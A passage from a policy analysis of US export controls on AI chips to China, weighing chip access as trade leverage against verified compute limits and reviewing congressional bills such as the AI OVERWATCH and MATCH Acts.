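Once Washington has traded chip access for economic concessions, it cannot offer the same access again in return for limits on AI compute. Suppose that access to better chips is worth 70 to Beijing, and that it would lose 50 by accepting training limits and inspections. Beijing should accept that trade. But if Washington has already given it access worth 30 in return for magnets, only 40 is left to offer, and Beijing should refuse. The Heritage Foundation (2026) made a broader version of this argument before the September summit, urging Trump to preserve his leverage on technology and not trade strategic advantages for "tactical stability".

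Washington has not used up much of its leverage so far. Beijing has accepted few H200s, Blackwell chips are still unsold to China, and Washington can offer access again with each new generation of chips. Selling chipmaking machines would use up more leverage, because they last longer and reduce China's need for American chips.

Repeated reversals may do more harm. Beijing needs assurance that relief will last, especially if it admits American inspectors to its data centres. Washington could cut off chips in a day, but China could not take back what the inspectors had learned. China would risk less if chip deliveries and inspections proceeded in small, matching stages. The staged release of ethane tankers in June 2025 worked this way, but it took only a week, whereas a limit on AI training would have to last through several US presidencies.

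Chips made in China leave Washington with less to offer and would not appear in a registry of imports. ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that domestic and smuggled chips together already provided nearly half of the computing power available to Chinese companies. Inspectors could still count domestic chips at China's few chip factories, but only with Beijing's permission, and Washington could not withhold those chips if Beijing broke the rules.

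Ansari warns that a few companies may no longer dominate chipmaking by the time the hardware for a treaty is ready. The development times he cites imply that secure metering begun in 2026 would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034. This forecast could be wrong in either direction. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could develop one kind of secure processor in under two years and add it to existing chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory, which would preserve Washington's leverage for longer.

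### Does the trade precedent carry over?

Like the trade deals, a compute agreement would exchange chip access for something China provides, but the two differ in ways that affect trust.

| | Chips for trade concessions | Chips for verified limits |
|---|---|---|
| What China provides | Magnets or soybean purchases | Limits on AI training and access for inspectors |
| How Washington checks | Monthly trade figures | Chip counts, computing logs and inspections |
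| Effect on the danger from the chips | None | Reduces it, if the limits hold |
| What Washington accepts at home | Usually nothing similar | Probably the same limits and inspections |

A Chinese limit on AI training is worth less to Washington the less sure it is that China will comply, which isn't true of soybean purchases. Suppose that selling a chip reduces US security by 60 units, and that Chinese limits would add 100 if compliance were certain. If Washington is only 50% confident that China will comply, the limits have an expected value of 50 and it should refuse the exchange. At 70% confidence, their expected value is 70 and it should accept. Better verification could therefore make an exchange possible where more practice in trade talks would not.

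The last row of the table may be the greater obstacle. Trump has resisted calls to slow AI down, arguing that this would help China catch up. With that view, he will find it much easier to give up a chip control for aircraft orders than to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. Xi's public remarks are more favourable to joint action, but he hasn't said he would accept inspections either.

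The trade deals show that Washington can ease chip controls and that the two governments can make a staged exchange, but not that either would accept intrusive checks. The deals could also make inspections harder to negotiate, because if Beijing can get a chip by buying soybeans, it has no reason to let inspectors in for the same chip. Selling the H200 has probably done little damage in this way, since Beijing wanted so few. Selling Blackwell chips or chipmaking machines for ordinary trade concessions would do much more, because Beijing might one day accept real limits in return for those products.

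## Can some controls be placed beyond bargaining?

American law does little to stop a president from offering Beijing Blackwell chips or chipmaking machines in return for soybean purchases, since courts rarely enforce the limits in the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). Analysts and members of Congress have suggested several ways to keep the most important controls out of trade talks. These range from a public promise to an act of Congress and differ mainly in who would have to agree before Washington could relax a control.

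### A public list

Just Security proposes the simplest step, which is for the administration to name the controls it will not negotiate. It argues that this would matter most to allies, and that Washington could then assure them it would relax controls only on items widely available elsewhere. Before giving up its own sales, an ally could check whether Washington had named the matching American control as non-negotiable.

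A president could easily publish a list of controls that are not open to bargaining, and could ignore it almost as easily. After Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's contradictory statements about the H20, allies would probably want to see Washington reject a tempting offer for a listed control before they relied on the list. The list would be more useful to Congress, which could hold officials to a specific promise.

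The usual objection to publishing a list of fixed controls is that Beijing will infer that all the others are negotiable. Suppose Beijing expects Washington to trade away three of ten controls but doesn't know which. Each then has a 30% chance of removal, which is above the 20% at which retaliation became worthwhile in the earlier example. If Washington publishes a list of five fixed controls, and Beijing believes it but still expects three removals, the chance falls to zero for those five and rises to 60% for the other five. Beijing would stop retaliating over the listed controls and push harder on the rest. The list therefore helps if Washington can accept losing the controls it leaves off, but does harm if officials leave off an important one because they couldn't agree about it.

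### Published rules and stated reasons

The H20, ethane and design-software restrictions were easy to trade partly because BIS had imposed them by letter. If BIS had to replace each letter with a published rule within a few months, it would have to explain the restriction to Congress, and companies could read the terms. Beijing would still have reason to doubt that the restriction would last, because Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule, which was a published rule, within six weeks. The requirement would also slow BIS somewhat, which matters when buyers are stockpiling.

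BIS can also write into a rule the conditions for relaxing it. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes this for countries suspected of passing chips on to China. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a company in such a country could have bought the equivalent of 1,700 Nvidia H100s a year without a licence. The proposal would have cut that to 200 but kept the higher limit for chips with approved security features, such as location checks or a way to restrict AI training. The rule is no longer in force, but BIS could apply the same method to other limits. It did something similar in 2016, when it exempted data from ordinary export restrictions if the sender encrypted it to a set standard. All the major American cloud companies now offer services that meet that standard.

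Under such a rule, a chipmaker can sell more abroad by making its chips safer, but a foreign government can't secure those sales through trade concessions such as buying soybeans. But Tao Burga, who wrote the proposal, would not extend it to China, because a determined state might defeat the security features.

BIS could commit to relaxing a control on China only when Chinese buyers can get an equivalent product in large quantities elsewhere. ECRA already requires it to consider this. But the officials who want a deal may also judge whether an equivalent exists, as Bessent did when he said Huawei had a match for the H20. Companies and allies would find the test more convincing if someone outside the negotiations applied it. H.R. 8287, a bill from April 2026, would have the State Department's intelligence bureau report on how well the chip controls are working.

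Relaxing controls by a published test also reduces their bargaining value. If Beijing knows that it will get a product anyway once Huawei can make enough of its own, it has less reason to offer concessions for earlier access, and none once the test is nearly met.

### Commitments to allies

Washington could also promise other governments that it would not relax certain controls without consulting them. CSIS recommends small coalitions for such coordination, because the Wassenaar Arrangement takes an average of three years to agree on a new or revised control and Russia can block any proposal. The United States and its allies began working around Russia in 2024 through a group CSIS calls "Wassenaar Minus One."

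Breaking a promise to consult would have consequences, even though no court would enforce it. If Washington let American toolmakers supply a Chinese chip plant again, the Netherlands could release ASML from the same restriction, and American companies would share the business with a Dutch competitor. Beijing would also see that a deal with Washington alone might not be enough to get the most advanced machines. One drawback is that Washington would also have to consult before relaxing a control for good reasons, and a reluctant ally could delay the decision.

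Chatham House sees another advantage in shared rules, since buyers evade controls through gaps between national systems. But it advises American allies to be careful about depending on AI systems they don't control, because Washington has become unpredictable. Allies may not want to align their policies more closely with Washington's until it has accepted domestic limits on bargaining over its own controls.

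### The bills in Congress

In 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) reports that the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it and that negotiators dropped it from the final annual defence bill.

That December, after Trump announced the H200 sales, Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875). The committee approved the bill in January and the Chip Security Act in March (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026; Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). On 22 April it approved 22 more measures, most of them on export controls (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary*, 2026).

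| Bill | Main provision | Committee vote in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875) | Bans sales of the most powerful chips to China and lets Congress review licences for others | 42–2, with one member voting present |
| Chip Security Act | Requires ways to check where exported chips are | 42–0 |
| MATCH Act (H.R. 8170) | Restricts chipmaking equipment and presses allies to do the same | 36–8 |
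| H.R. 8284 | Requires a presumption of denial for sensitive technology | 43–1 |
| H.R. 8169 | Speeds up decisions on Entity List changes | 44–0 |
| H.R. 8289 | Speeds up licence decisions | 44–0 |
| H.R. 8287 | Requires a report on how well the chip controls work | 43–0 |
| H.R. 8036 | Lets the State, Defense and Energy secretaries propose export rules to a review board | 25–19 |

Several of these bills would limit bargaining indirectly. Officials can tighten a control without announcing it by delaying licenses, and faster decisions would make this harder. In a CSIS survey of technology companies, 54% said they had lost business because of licensing delays. A government can also make a concession by not looking for smuggled chips. The Senate version of the Chip Security Act would require exporters to report chips that had been diverted or tampered with, which would make it harder for officials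 to ignore them.

H.R. 8036, which had the narrowest vote of the day, addresses Bessent's complaint about Commerce's power over new restrictions. If other secretaries could propose rules, a commerce secretary who feared a trade war could not block a control just by declining to write it.

The three named bills are now close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but only a committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Senate Republicans had agreed to add chip measures to a package of amendments, but the defence bill was stuck until after the elections.

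Tim Scott had not backed the chip bills before 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last the negotiators needed, and that they might release the final text within days. Both chambers must still pass the bill, and Trump must sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so Trump would find it harder to veto the chip measures as part of that bill than on their own. But the GAIN AI Act was also included in a defence bill before negotiators removed it.

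### How firmly would the AI OVERWATCH Act bind a president?

Under the version that the committee approved in January, the Commerce Department would have to refuse every licence to sell chips more powerful than the H200 to China, with no waivers. The ban would also cover less powerful chips that exceed a lower threshold and were first marketed after 1 January 2026, to stop Nvidia from designing a new chip just below the limit, as it did with the H20.

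For existing chips such as the H200, Commerce would have to notify two committees at least 30 days before approving a licence. Congress could block the sale in that time by passing a joint resolution. But the president could veto the resolution, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of both chambers, so 34 senators would be enough to sustain the veto. The bill borrows this procedure from a 1976 law on arms exports. Khawam counts about 300 resolutions against arms sales under that law, none of which blocked a sale.

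The review could still influence a president. Khawam explains that the State Department usually tells committee leaders about arms sales weeks before the formal notice, and generally waits if one of them objects. This is a custom, so a president in a hurry to close a trade deal could ignore it. The formal notice would at least make each sale public before it happened.

The Congressional Research Service says the bill would require Congress to approve each licence by law, but Khawam, Roll Call and FDD Action's endorsement of the bill, *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), all say that Congress could only block licences. If Congress had to approve each sale, it could keep the chips out of China by doing nothing, but if it could only block licences, the sales would go ahead unless it acted.

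The outright ban is much firmer, because a president who wanted to lift it early would need a new law, which usually takes 60 Senate votes. Beijing and allied governments could both see that he couldn't trade it away by himself. But the ban may not last long. The January bill barred Blackwell sales for two years, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026), and the December version bars them for at least 18 months. If the period starts when Trump signs the bill in December 2026, it could end in June 2028, about seven months before he leaves office, so Beijing might wait for it to expire.

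Faisal says the December version also covers Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Depending on the final wording, Trump might then be unable to give Xi all the relief he wants from the November rule.

### What a statute costs

Darrell Issa, a Republican who voted present in January, told his colleagues that "Congress is not a good regulator". Chip technology changes faster than most laws. The January bill would have fixed its performance limits for at least 24 months after the administration submitted an AI strategy to Congress. If Huawei doubled the power of its chips every year, as it plans to, its best chip would be four times as powerful at the end of those 24 months, and the law might bar Nvidia from selling China chips worse than Huawei's.

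Congress has restricted exports this way before. In 1998, worried about technology reaching China, it reclassified commercial satellites as defence goods and moved their control from the Commerce Department to the State Department. It did not let the president ease those rules until January 2013, by which time European manufacturers were advertising satellites without American parts. Even then, Congress kept special restrictions on China. A statute can therefore keep export controls, including mistaken ones, in place through several presidencies.

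David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a social media post saying that the AI OVERWATCH Act "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China". He was right that a president can't bargain with a control he can't lift. The bill's supporters want that limit because they think Blackwell chips are too dangerous to trade for magnets. Trump could also refuse Xi more convincingly if both knew that Congress had barred him from lifting the control, and he could still bargain with tariffs or H200 licences.

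The stronger version of Sacks's objection concerns a future AI agreement. Under the January text, a president could not offer Blackwell chips even in exchange for verified limits on Chinese AI training. Congress could avoid this by allowing licences once inspectors confirmed that China was keeping to such limits. This exception would preserve some leverage, but only for winning security concessions. Congress would need to draft it carefully, or a president might claim that a vague Chinese promise met the condition.

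### Chipmaking equipment as a test

Equipment controls are a test of whether Washington can keep one kind of control fixed while it trades others, because many analysts and members of Congress consider them the most important. Mast said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that without this equipment China "can't make their own chips".

Washington appears to have kept its existing equipment controls out of the deals so far, since none of the known exchanges directly relaxed them. But U.S. officials don't seem to have said publicly that the equipment was not negotiable. Beijing may have asked for it and been refused, or it may never have asked.

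The Affiliates Rule is a partial exception. Washington suspended it as part of a trade truce, which probably made it easier to sell equipment to subsidiaries of listed Chinese chipmakers.

Washington has been less firm about new equipment controls. The White House called for controls on components in July 2025, but in April 2026 the administration was still holding back on significant new curbs, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026). China can use the delay to buy parts and older machines that current rules allow. A control can therefore lose much of its effect during a truce even if nobody trades it away.

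Allies also distinguish between existing controls and new ones. The Dutch have kept their 2023 equipment controls while lobbying against the MATCH Act, with some success. Faisal reports that negotiators replaced a ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement to get American permission. BIS could then decide which Chinese plants ASML may service, and the president could offer those permissions to Beijing or The Hague, even though the Act is meant to prevent such bargaining.

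It is harder to tell whether Beijing regards the equipment controls as fixed. It denounced the plan to put the three bills into the defence bill in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), but it objects to most American controls. Its spending on Chinese-made machines suggests that it expects the controls to last, but the spending would also make sense if Beijing thought Washington might lift the controls and later restore them.

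The equipment controls have lasted without a public list or a new statute, perhaps because Washington could offer chips instead. If Congress bans sales of the best chips but lets the president decide on equipment, Beijing may start asking for equipment. That risk is a good reason to pass the AI OVERWATCH and MATCH Acts together.

### Talks about the rules themselves

CSIS wants Washington to stop imposing controls for leverage and to talk with Beijing about how both countries use export controls in general. The two governments would discuss standards for controlling a product, how a company gets onto or off a list, how officials check who is using an export, and how far each country's rules may reach abroad. CSIS expects the talks to be "arduous and frustrating" but thinks the alternative is a continuing arms race in export controls.

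Such talks could avoid bargaining over particular chips. For example, both governments could publish what a listed company must do to get off a list. A company could then earn its removal by changing its behaviour instead of waiting for a summit. Chinese companies would have a reason to allow inspections, and American officials could justify each removal on security grounds.

Beijing could use the talks to delay new controls. If Washington promised 60 days' notice of each one, it would prevent some surprises, such as the guidance on Huawei's chips that came a day after the Geneva deal. But Chinese companies would use those 60 days to stockpile, as they did before the Dutch equipment rules changed. Washington could reasonably agree to explain its controls promptly after imposing them, and give advance notice only of measures that stockpiling would not defeat.

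Washington and Beijing's suspended 50% ownership rules would be a practical place to start. The two governments could agree on how a subsidiary might prove that it doesn't pass goods to its parent, and exempt any that prove it. Each government would then ease a restriction because a particular risk had fallen, without requiring the other to buy anything.
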